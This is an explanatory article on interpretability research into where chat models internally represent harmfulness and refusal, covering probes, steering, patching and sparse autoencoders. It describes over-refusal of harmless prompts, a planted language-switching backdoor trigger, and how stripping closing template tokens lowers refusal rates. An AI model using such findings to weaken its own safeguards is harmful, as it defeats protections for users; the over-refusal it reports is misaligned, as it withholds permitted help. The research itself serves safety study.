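# Where inside the prompt language models internally represent harmfulness

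## How a prompt becomes internal states that can be read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Companies that turn one into a chat assistant also train it to decline requests that could lead to harm. As the model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each piece of the prompt. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, record these numbers and look for places where they differ between harmful and harmless prompts.

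Suppose a user writes, "Give me a recipe for lentil soup, and tell me how to break into my neighbour's house", and the assistant refuses the whole message. The refusal has several possible explanations. The network may have distinguished the burglary clause from the soup clause internally, then refused everything because one clause was bad. It may have computed a single assessment of the whole message, without tying it to particular words. Or the phrase "break into" may have been enough to trigger the refusal on its own. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which of the network's internal numbers belong to which part of the prompt, how information travels between the parts, and what measuring those numbers can establish.

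### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a starting vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state or, in many papers, a residual-stream activation. Gaperon-8B, the model analyzed in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 40 tokens therefore produces 1,280 hidden states in that model, or about five million numbers.

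Two operations make the revision. Attention brings in information from other tokens: for each token, the layer calculates a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and mixes their transformed vectors in those proportions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on one token's vector at a time and brings in nothing from elsewhere. The layer adds both results to the vector it started from. In the notation of Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, slightly simplified, the hidden state of a token at layer l is

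h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

If a token enters a layer as (1, 2) and attention adds (0.5, 0), the sum is (1.5, 2). The MLP takes this sum as its input, rather than the vector that entered the layer (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). If the MLP then adds (0, −1), the token leaves the layer as (1.5, 1).

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a hidden state is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that information written to this vector therefore stays there unless a later layer removes it. A trace of harmfulness written at layer 9 may still be there at layer 20. The same vector also carries grammar, topic, position and much else, and different layers can store different information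 along different directions in it. Researchers therefore search for directions that represent harmfulness, and seldom expect a single one of the vector's 4,096 numbers to do so.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the prompt's final token by a matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The first token of a refusal is therefore predicted from that single hidden state.

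### What each position can cover

Attention in these models lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a token's hidden state describes the prompt up to that point. For example, the requests "How do I kill the lights?" and "How do I kill the witness?" have identical hidden states at the word "kill", at every layer, because the text is the same up to there. No method of reading the hidden states at that word could distinguish the harmless request from the harmful one. The hidden states can first differ at "lights" and "witness".

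In the soup message, the burglary clause comes second, so by the same rule the hidden states over the soup clause contain no information about it. If the burglary clause came first, attention could carry information about it forward into the states over "lentil soup". A harmless word can therefore have a hidden state that looks harmful, which makes it harder to find the dangerous passage by scoring tokens one at a time.

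A chat model receives the user's words inside a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens that mark whose turn it is. Zhao and colleagues list the templates of the three models they studied, all released in 2023 or 2024. Llama 2's template puts one marker before the instruction and another after it. Llama 3's template puts a header naming the user before the instruction, then follows the instruction with an end-of-turn marker, a header naming the assistant, and a line break. Qwen2's template ends with an end-of-message marker, a marker that opens a new message, and the word "assistant".

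The research repeatedly refers to two positions in the prompt. The last request token, written t_inst, is the final token of what the user wrote. The special tokens after it are the closing template tokens, which papers also call post-instruction tokens. The last of these is the last template token, written t_post-inst. The comparison below shows three positions in "How do I kill the lights?" with Llama 3's template around it, where the question mark is its own token.

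| Position | What its hidden state can draw on | What lies out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "kill" | The user's header and "How do I kill" | "the lights?" and the closing template tokens |
| "?" (t_inst) | The user's header and the whole request | The closing template tokens |
| The line break after the assistant's header (t_post-inst) | The whole prompt | Only the reply, which does not exist yet |

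Both t_inst and t_post-inst have access to the entire request. The closing tokens are the same for every prompt, so they add no information about what the user wants, but they give the model more positions at which to process the request. Most earlier work on refusal looked only at t_post-inst, the only position with access to the whole prompt and the one from which the reply starts. Zhao and colleagues compared it with t_inst and found harmfulness mainly at t_inst and refusal mainly at t_post-inst. This division cannot cleanly separate understanding the request from preparing the reply, because a hidden state can also hold information about tokens the model has not yet produced.

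### Directions, cosines, probes and steering

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but the standard measurements work the same way in two. Suppose that at t_inst, in some layer, two harmful prompts have the states (3, 4) and (5, 2), and two harmless prompts have (0, 0) and (2, −2). The harmful average is (4, 3) and the harmless average is (1, −1). The difference-of-means direction is one average minus the other:

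v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless) = (4, 3) − (1, −1) = (3, 4)

The harmfulness direction is this vector calculated at t_inst from harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal direction is calculated the same way at t_post-inst, by subtracting the average state of accepted prompts from that of refused ones. The calculation doesn't guarantee that v represents harm. If the harmful prompts in the sample were also longer or ruder, v would include length or rudeness too.

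To ask how far a new state points along v, researchers often use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For a new state (5, 0) and the direction (3, 4), the dot product is 15 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 15/25, or 0.6. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the cosine, so the state (10, 0) also gives 0.6.

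Zhao and colleagues sort prompts by taking a state's cosine with the harmful group's average and subtracting its cosine with the harmless group's average. If the difference is above zero, they place the state in the harmful group. In the example, (5, 0) has a cosine of 0.80 with the harmful average and about 0.71 with the harmless one. The difference is about 0.09, so the state falls narrowly in the harmful group. They chose zero for convenience and acknowledge that the right threshold may lie elsewhere, since the groups probably overlap.

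Hidden states are far from random, so random vectors are a poor baseline for judging the size of a cosine between them. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, and by that standard 0.1 is large. But Kulumba and colleagues caution that the vectors in late layers tend to point in similar directions, which inflates the cosines between them whatever the texts are about.

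A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. In its usual form, logistic regression, it multiplies the state by a set of weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a probability:

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Suppose training gives w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2. The state (5, 0) then gives 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, and the state (0, 0) gives −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to reduce mistakes, while the averaging method computes its direction without taking mistakes into account, so the two methods can yield different directions from the same prompts.

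A flexible enough classifier can memorise its training examples and score well regardless of what the states contain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed, which is to train the probe again on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. Linear probes tended to keep a large gap between the two scores, while more complex probes often did well on both, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

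Averages, cosines and probes leave the computation alone. Steering changes it. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, and watches what the model then writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. With α = 1, the harmless average (1, −1) becomes (1, −1) + (3, 4) = (4, 3), the harmful average; with α = 0.5 it moves only halfway, to (2.5, 1). The probe above would now output 0.94 instead of 0.10, but this follows from the addition itself, so the informative result is a change in the reply. The size of that change depends on α. In experiments with directions for depression, joy and evil, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that the probability of the concept in the output follows an S-shaped curve as α grows. A weak push may therefore do almost nothing, even if a slightly stronger push in the same direction has a strong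 effect.

### Readable, used and reportable

Three claims about the soup message each need their own kind of evidence, and any one of them could be true without the next. The first is that a probe can detect from the hidden states that the burglary clause is harmful. The second is that the model refuses because of the information the probe picks up. The third is that the model can name that clause as the problem if someone asks.

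A probe measures whether information is available in a model's internal state, not whether the model makes causal use of it (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data in which one linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' hidden states. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues credit the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with finding many kinds of information in hidden states, but caution that drawing conclusions from the presence of information still requires care.

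A probe can also miss information that the model uses. Gaperon-8B's developers planted a harmless trigger in it, a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish ordinary French from ordinary English, and through much of the middle and later layers, those probes classified the triggered text as English. Yet disrupting the state at the last position in any of those layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal was there in a form the probes had not learned to detect. Similarly, a low score from a harmfulness probe on a clause is weak evidence that the model does not represent that clause as harmful.

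Interventions can test whether the model uses the information. Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to change the output, and removing or disrupting a state tests whether the output depends on it. Both methods can mislead, because a large added vector can push a state to values that no real prompt would produce, and disruption can affect more than the intended target. For example, corrupting that last position in Gaperon-8B also damaged the model's general abilities.

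The simplest way to test what a model can report is to ask it. Zhao and colleagues add the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after the request and instruct the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The answer is also model output, and it depends on wording. Some models ignored the question and responded to the original request, so the team had to adapt the phrasing to each model. Ferrando and colleagues cite several studies in which models gave explanations of their own behaviour that sounded right to people but did not match the models' internal computation. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) is more optimistic about models' access to their own hidden states. Even on that view, a correct answer about the burglary clause would not establish that the same information had caused the refusal.

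### The prompts that supply the labels

Every direction and probe inherits its idea of harm from the prompts behind it. Four public collections matter most here.

- AdvBench contains plainly worded harmful requests, nearly all of which the models in Zhao and colleagues' study refused.
- Sorry-Bench sorts harmful requests into 44 classes, some of which models often accept, and so it supplies examples of harm without refusal.
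- Alpaca is a collection of everyday instructions for training assistants, and it serves as the harmless side of the comparison.
- XSTest's harmless prompts contain alarming words; Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

Refusing a harmless request of that last kind is called over-refusal. Together, the collections let researchers collect examples of all four combinations of harmful or harmless with refused or accepted, to check whether a direction tracks the content of the request or the model's response to it. Their labels apply to whole prompts, so a direction built from them does not identify which words in a mixed message made it harmful.

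## The harmfulness signal at the end of the request

When a chat model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, harm and refusal always occur together, so a difference between the two groups' hidden states could reflect either one. Earlier studies had found that refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless prompts form separate clusters at the last template token, and researchers often assumed that the gap between the clusters represented harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues tested that assumption by adding prompts that the model wrongly accepted or refused.

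Zhao and colleagues released the study in July 2025, presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year, and revised it in July 2026. They studied Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. The labels "7B" and "8B" mean 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.

### Mistakes that separate harm from refusal

The study labels each prompt as harmful or harmless based on the collection it came from, and as refused or accepted based on the model's reply. This makes four groups. The model's mistakes are the accepted harmful requests and the refused harmless ones, such as "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?", which Llama 3 refused. All four groups contain plainly worded requests that are not embedded in longer text.

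The researchers average the hidden states of refused harmful requests to get one centre and those of accepted harmless requests to get another. They then check which centre is closer to the requests the model handled wrongly. An accepted harmful request resembles the first group in content and the second in outcome, so its location shows whether content or outcome matters more at that position.

| Mistaken response | Nearer centre if states group by harmfulness | Nearer centre if states group by refusal |
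|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Testing both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones guards against a badly placed boundary between the centres. If the boundary were too close to the harmless centre, unusual prompts of every kind would land on the harmful side. The accepted harmful requests alone would then seem to support grouping by harmfulness, but the refused harmless requests would land there too and contradict that explanation. Under either hypothesis in the table, the two groups should fall on opposite sides.

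AdvBench and a similar collection, JailbreakBench, contain few harmful requests that the models accept under the full chat template, so the researchers added some from Sorry-Bench. They found accepted harmful requests more easily for the t_inst comparison, because the models refuse less when the prompt stops at that token. Some requests counted as accepted in that comparison are therefore ones the model would normally refuse. If their states resemble those of refused harmful requests, the reason could be that the state at t_inst already encodes whether the model would normally refuse. The refused harmless requests are better evidence. Llama 3 refused the employment question under its default template, so if the state at t_inst encoded refusal, that question would be grouped with the harmful requests.

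### The score and the two "beliefs"

For a hidden state h at one position and one layer, the score is

s = cos(h, refused-harmful centre) − cos(h, accepted-harmless centre)

Both centres come from the same position and layer as h, and a positive score places h with the refused harmful requests.

In a made-up example, a model accepts a harmful request whose state at t_inst is (4, 3). The refused harmful centre there is (3, 4) and the accepted harmless centre is (5, 0), so the cosines are 0.96 and 0.80, and s = 0.16. At t_post-inst, the request's state is (5, 0) and the centres are (0, 5) and (4, 3), so the cosines are 0 and 0.80, and s = −0.80. The request is therefore closer to the refused harmful prompts at t_inst but closer to the accepted harmless prompts at t_post-inst.

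The score is closely related to a linear probe. If u₁ and u₂ are the two centres scaled to length one, then

s = (h / |h|) · (u₁ − u₂)

The sign of s therefore gives the same classification as a linear probe with weights u₁ − u₂ and the constant b fixed at zero, a threshold the researchers chose for convenience. If the cosine similarity between the two centres is 0.95, no state can score above about 0.32, because that is the length of u₁ − u₂. A score that looks small may be close to the maximum for its layer.

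To get one number per request, the researchers average the score over all L layers of the model:

belief of harmfulness = (1/L) × sum over layers of s at t_inst

belief of refusal = (1/L) × sum over layers of s at t_post-inst

If three layers had t_inst scores of 0.16, 0.30 and −0.04, the belief of harmfulness would be their average, 0.14. "Belief" here means only this average and doesn't imply conviction or awareness. Layers whose centres are far apart influence the average more because they can produce larger scores.

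For both beliefs, the centres come mainly from refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, and only the position differs. The calculation itself doesn't tie one belief to harm and the other to refusal, so their names depend entirely on where the model's mistakes (accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones) fall relative to the centres.

Zhao and colleagues plotted the two beliefs against each other for a sample of requests to Llama 2 and found a fairly strong positive correlation among the requests the model handled correctly. This is weak evidence that the beliefs are linked, because two groups at opposite corners of a plot produce a correlation even if the beliefs are unrelated within each group. The model's mistakes are more informative, since many harmful requests it accepted still had a positive belief of harmfulness, while harmless requests it refused had a low one.

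### Opposite groupings at the two positions

At t_inst, accepted harmful requests tended to be closer to the refused harmful centre, and refused harmless requests tended to be closer to the accepted harmless centre, which is consistent with grouping by harmfulness. At t_post-inst, the pattern reversed. Accepted harmful requests were closer to the accepted harmless centre, and refused harmless requests were closer to the refused harmful centre, which is consistent with grouping by refusal.

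These are group tendencies, and individual requests can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Moving the threshold would change how many do, but it would not remove the reversal. The accepted harmful requests score higher than the refused harmless ones at t_inst and lower at t_post-inst, wherever the threshold is set.

The closing template tokens are the same for every request, so the change in grouping must come from the model's processing at those tokens. This change also affects how to interpret earlier measurements at t_post-inst. When a harmful prompt's state there resembles a harmless prompt's, the model may have failed to register the harm, or it may just be about to answer both prompts.

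### Why the neighbouring tokens do worse

Zhao and colleagues then extended the comparison from two positions to every position from two tokens before t_inst through t_post-inst. They averaged the score over the middle layers, 9 to 20, where their steering experiments had worked best. A position passed if accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful centre there and refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless centre. Only t_inst passed in all three models. Directions taken at t_inst also had the largest effect on Qwen2's and Llama 3's answers when the researchers asked them whether a request could cause harm.

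The test is strict because a position must pass in all three models to count. It is also harder for earlier positions to pass, since less of the request comes before them. In "How do I kill the lights?", the two tokens before t_inst are "the" and "lights". At "the", the state is the same as in the request about killing the witness, so it cannot reflect the difference in harm. At "lights", the state has access to everything except the question mark, so a failure there needs another explanation. The model may put together its assessment of the request only at the punctuation mark, once the content is complete. Or the final tokens themselves may differ between harmful and harmless prompts, and the score may pick up that difference.

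The researchers tested only the last three tokens of the request, which leaves 37 unexamined in a request of 40 tokens. The claim "only t_inst" therefore holds only relative to its close neighbours, and harmfulness might be just as easy to read somewhere in the middle of the request.

### How the requests end

The final tokens of harmful and harmless prompts may well differ, because punctuation varies between prompt collections. In the data for *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while only 0.1% of the harmless Alpaca prompts ended in punctuation. A classifier that used only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper removes the final punctuation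 before it measures hidden states. Without that step, a direction computed at t_inst could represent the full stop.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how large the effect can be. They computed a harm direction at t_inst in one-billion-parameter models from 75 separate training runs, then calculated how much of the variation between prompts along that direction the final token alone could explain. It explained 97% to 99% in 71 runs but only 3% to 5% in the other four, where the researchers do not know what the direction represents. In their data, 84% of harmful requests ended in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones. In AdvBench and Alpaca, the harmful requests had the final punctuation instead, but a difference in either direction can distort the measurement.

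The final token only partly explained where prompts fell along the direction. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average for each final token, models from different training runs still placed the prompts in similar positions, with a correlation of 0.74 for most sets of training data. The models therefore share some further signal at t_inst, though the correlation does not establish that this signal is harmfulness.

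The grouping in Zhao and colleagues' study could partly have the same cause. Their harmful requests, refused or accepted, come from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench. Their refused harmless requests come from XSTest, and the accepted harmless ones come from XSTest and Alpaca. The requests that the model wrongly accepted or refused therefore share sources with correctly handled requests of the same harmfulness label. If those sources differ in how requests end, states at t_inst could group by ending and appear to group by harmfulness. Comparing neighbouring positions cannot rule this out, because a difference in final punctuation first appears at t_inst.

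Some evidence suggests that punctuation is not the whole explanation. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests makes the models more likely to answer that those requests could cause harm, and there is no obvious reason why a direction for full stops would do that. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a partly similar result for directions that separate true statements from false ones, which remained very similar, especially in later layers, when the last token changed from a colon to a full stop. But that change applied to true and false statements alike, so much of its effect would cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, while a difference in endings between harmful and harmless requests does not cancel. Repeating the four-group comparison with the same endings in every group would test t_inst more directly.

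### Larger and newer models

Zhao and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they used models of seven or eight billion parameters, which were already small when the study appeared. They warn that the findings may not hold for larger models. They describe the work as an existence proof and accept that harmfulness and refusal may be interleaved in other ways elsewhere in the network.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) later took directions from the same two positions in five other models, but did not repeat the four-group comparison. The models were released in 2024 and came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and then diverged, with the clearest separation in layers 20 to 28. At the layers Chua and colleagues selected for comparing the families, the two directions were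 most distinct in Llama and Gemma and most similar in Mistral and Qwen. The separation between harm and refusal therefore depends on the model and the layer, and averaging a belief score over all layers hides the variation between them.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports results for GPT-OSS, a newer and larger model family from OpenAI. Along a direction taken from the instruction token, the average scores of harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, almost no harmless request would score above a harmful one. This direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction, so the two are nearly perpendicular. These results make it less likely that the signal at t_inst is peculiar to small models. The comparison of mistakes is still needed, because a low cosine shows that two directions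 differ but not which one tracks harmfulness.

### A summary without a location

It is reasonable to expect a signal about the whole request at t_inst because harmfulness often depends on a combination of words, such as "kill" with "witness", and t_inst is the first position where the model always has access to all of them. The state there can summarize the request well without containing a usable record of which words made it harmful.

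The message about soup and burglary could also put the burglary clause first: "Tell me how to break into my neighbour's house, and give me a recipe for lentil soup". If the score at t_inst is positive, attention has presumably carried something forward from the burglary clause, because nothing near the end is dangerous. With the clauses in the opposite order, the message ends at "house" and could have exactly the same score, so a single score for the whole message cannot distinguish the two cases.

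The full hidden state contains much more than this number, and another direction in it might encode which clause made the request harmful. The centres are unlikely to reveal such a direction, because each is an average over many requests whose harmful words fall in different places, and averaging tends to remove information about position.

Short, direct requests are also ambiguous because the dangerous words are so close to the end, as in "Tell me how to break into a house". A high score at t_inst could mean that the model summarises requests at their end, or that its states look harmful near harmful words. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need requests in which a long harmless passage follows a dangerous one. If the score at t_inst remained high, that would support the summary explanation, but if it faded as the harmless passage grew longer, the signal would be more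 local.

Earlier tokens can also contain a readable harmfulness signal. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) applied harmfulness probes to every token of a composite prompt about employment scams, and the high scores tended to fall on manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords. These scores come closer to locating harmfulness within the prompt than a score at t_inst can. But the keywords alone could produce the same pattern, even if the model had not assessed the request as a whole.

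## The refusal signal on the chat template's closing tokens

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction at the closing template tokens that controlled whether a model refused. They chose these tokens to study how a model prepares its response. They tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, all released in 2023 or 2024, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. After this paper, interpretability work on refusal concentrated on the closing tokens.

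### How Arditi and colleagues chose the direction

The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each model. At every closing template token and every layer, they subtracted the model's average internal state on the harmless requests from its average on the harmful ones. Llama 3's template ends with five tokens and the 8B model has 32 layers, so this gives 160 candidate directions. They then tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and kept the one that controlled refusal most strongly with the least effect on other behaviour.

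The candidate directions came from a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, but the one selected was the one that best controlled refusal. Because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests, this direction could easily be mistaken for one that represented harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues cite later work that interpreted a change along it as a change in whether the model represented the request as harmful.

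Some replies suggest that adding the refusal direction makes a model represent a harmless request as harmful. When Arditi and colleagues added it to Gemma 7B's hidden states and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". But refusals usually come with a reason, so the model may have started to refuse and then produced a suitable one.

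The search also left out the request's own tokens, so it could show that a closing token carries a direction that controls refusal, but not that the request's tokens lack one.

### Prompts without the closing tokens

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the closing tokens matter by giving three models harmful requests from AdvBench, once with the full template and once with nothing after the request.

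| Model | Refused with closing tokens | Refused without them | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85.3% | 14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 58.9% | 37.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 98% | 81.3% | 16.7 |

Without the closing tokens, the model predicts the first word of its reply from the state at t_inst. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may not form a refusal signal until they process the closing tokens. The results support a weaker claim, because all three models still refused most of the requests without those tokens. The state at t_inst, or the states at the first few words of the reply, must have contained enough information to produce those refusals.

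The drop may also overstate how often the models complied. The study counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", and counts everything else as acceptance. A prompt that stops at t_inst contains no marker that the user has finished, so the model may continue the user's message or write something incoherent. Either reply would count as acceptance, even though the model did not answer the harmful request.

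### Attention to the template

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose that this dependence on the closing tokens is a general weakness of safety training. Their hypothesis, template-anchored safety alignment, is that a model decides whether to refuse mainly from information gathered at the closing tokens and makes too little use of the request's own tokens. They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, so that every position in one prompt had a counterpart in the other.

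Their first evidence comes from attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and calculate separate sets of weights over the tokens. For each head, the researchers took the weights at the last template token, added up those on the request and those on the closing tokens, and averaged each sum over the prompts. They then compared harmful and harmless prompts:

shift(region) = weight on region in harmful prompts − weight on region in harmless prompts

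Suppose an attention head puts 0.30 of its weight on the request and 0.20 on the closing tokens when the prompt is harmless, but 0.15 on the request and 0.35 on the closing tokens when it is harmful. The rest goes to the tokens before the request. The shift from harmless to harmful is −0.15 for the request and +0.15 for the closing tokens.

In all six models, large attention shifts towards the closing tokens were more common than large shifts away from them, and the opposite was true for the request. For example, one head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B put much of its attention weight at the final line break on "tea" when the prompt asked about types of green tea. The weight moved to "assistant" in the template when the prompt asked how to get around plagiarism detection software.

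The two example prompts also differ in punctuation, since only the tea request ends in a full stop. More generally, an attention weight shows how much a head draws on a token, but not what information the head takes from it or whether that information affects the reply.

### Swapping information between prompts

To test whether the information matters, Leong and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of the model's computation on one prompt with the corresponding part from another. They patched the value vectors, which contain the information other tokens can take from each token and which an attention head mixes according to its attention weights. While the model processed a harmful prompt, they replaced the value vectors in one region with those from the paired harmless prompt and left the other region's unchanged.

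They measured the result with a compliance score. This is the dot product of the final-layer state at the last template token with a direction, the average harmless state minus the average harmful one. In cross-validation, where the researchers tested the direction on prompts they had not used to compute it, it sorted harmful from harmless prompts with 98.7% accuracy on average. They then scaled the change in the score:

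normalised effect = (patched score − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

If the harmful prompt scores −10, the harmless one +10 and the patched one +2, the effect is 12/20, or 0.6. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means the patched prompt scores the same as the harmless one.

The researchers ranked the heads by importance and patched them cumulatively, starting with the most important. Patching just a few heads at the closing tokens raised the score substantially. The plotted effects reached very roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the model. Patching the request had much less effect, and in most models a wide gap remained even after hundreds of heads were patched.

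This is good evidence that the last template token gets most of the information that determines its compliance score from the other closing tokens, and relatively little directly from the request. But the comparison cannot show that the model assesses harm at the template, because anything at the closing tokens that distinguishes a harmful prompt must originally have come from the request. Patching the request left the closing tokens' value vectors at their harmful values, so information that had already moved from the request to the template stayed there. The model could assess harm at t_inst, copy the result to the closing tokens and produce the same curves.

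### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at how signals in the request relate to signals at the template. They studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of vectors from a large fixed collection:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

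Each vector v is a feature, each number a is its activation, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features at once, so most activations are zero. For example, if b is zero and the features are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the state (3.6, 0.8) is three times the first feature plus the second, so the activations are 3, 1 and 0. The collection for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 features per layer, eight for each dimension of the hidden state. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

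Yeo and colleagues selected the ten features at each layer that were closest to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each feature affected the first word of the reply, using "I" as a sign of refusal because many refusals begin "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effects. They did this separately for seven categories of harm, such as fraud and physical harm. They called the features that made the top 20 in all seven categories refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest harm features.

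These names depend on how many categories a feature appears in. A feature that represented harmfulness in general would appear in all seven categories and be labelled a refusal feature. The starting pool is also biased toward features that resemble the refusal direction, so the method may miss harm features that point in other directions.

The harm features often matched particular words in the request. For example, a feature the researchers labelled "risky behavior" had its greatest effect at the word "overdosing". The researchers looked for these words only outside the closing tokens, because they wanted to find where each feature first appeared and features tended to be strongly active on the closing tokens too. A harm feature can therefore match a word in the request and still be active on the closing tokens.

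The refusal features were most active on the closing tokens. To test whether they depended on the harm features, Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features there. Their activation fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many randomly chosen features reduced it by only 5% and 19%, respectively. This supports the idea that signs of harm lead to a refusal signal at the template. But they suppressed the harm features at every token, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the trigger words and how much from harm features active on the closing tokens.

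### Missing signal or unfamiliar input

Yeo and colleagues also removed the closing tokens, and both of their models refused much less often. Safety training uses prompts in the full template, so a prompt that ends right after the request is unlike any the models saw in that training. After looking more closely, the researchers attributed the lower refusal rate to this unfamiliar input, and not necessarily to missing refusal features.

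Their measurements fit both explanations. In the same experiment, the refusal features' activation fell sharply in both models when the closing tokens were missing. The missing tokens may have weakened the refusal signal while the unfamiliar format also disrupted the reply. Yeo and colleagues do not estimate the size of either effect, so it is unclear how much each contributed to Llama 3's drop of 37 percentage points in Zhao and colleagues' test.

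Reading the replies could help show whether the main cause is unfamiliar input or a weaker refusal signal. Unfamiliar input should make many of the replies without a refusal incoherent or off topic, while a weaker signal should make more of them fluent answers to the request. Counting stock refusal phrases cannot distinguish these cases. In other experiments, Yeo and colleagues found that this method treated repetitive and irrelevant text as compliance, so they judged replies with a trained classifier instead.

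### A different template after the request

Another way to separate the explanations is to replace the closing tokens with different text. Li, Yao and colleagues did this in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) while studying which layers distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. They used four models from 2023 and 2024, drawn from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Phi-3 families.

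At every layer, researchers measured the angle between the final-position states of two ordinary requests, and the angle between those of an ordinary request and a harmful one. The difference between the two angles, averaged over 500 random selections, was close to zero in the first few layers, grew in the middle layers and then levelled off. The researchers found no such gap in the versions of three of the models from before safety training.

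The main experiment used the Alpaca project's template, which puts a plain-text heading, "### Response:", after the request. Repeating the analysis with each model's own chat template changed the curves only slightly, and the gap appeared and levelled off at nearly the same layers.

This counts against a strong version of Leong and colleagues' hypothesis, in which the distinction depends on the particular special tokens used in training. It is compatible with the claim that models rely on the tokens after the request, because both templates put some there. Li and colleagues did not test a prompt with nothing after the request. Their curves describe the average separation between groups of prompts, which could stay the same even if the model responded differently to some individual requests.

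Refusal rates also suggest that a plain-text heading can have most of the effect of the special tokens. With the Alpaca template, Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B complied with 5.8% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, and Llama 2 7B with 1.4%. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the share of replies without a refusal was 4% for Llama 3 and zero for Llama 2 with the standard closing tokens, but 41% and 15% without them. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured refusal differently and the Alpaca template also adds an introduction before the request. The heading signals that the model's reply comes next and adds several positions at which the model can process the request. Either could explain the higher refusal rate.

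### What the closing tokens contribute

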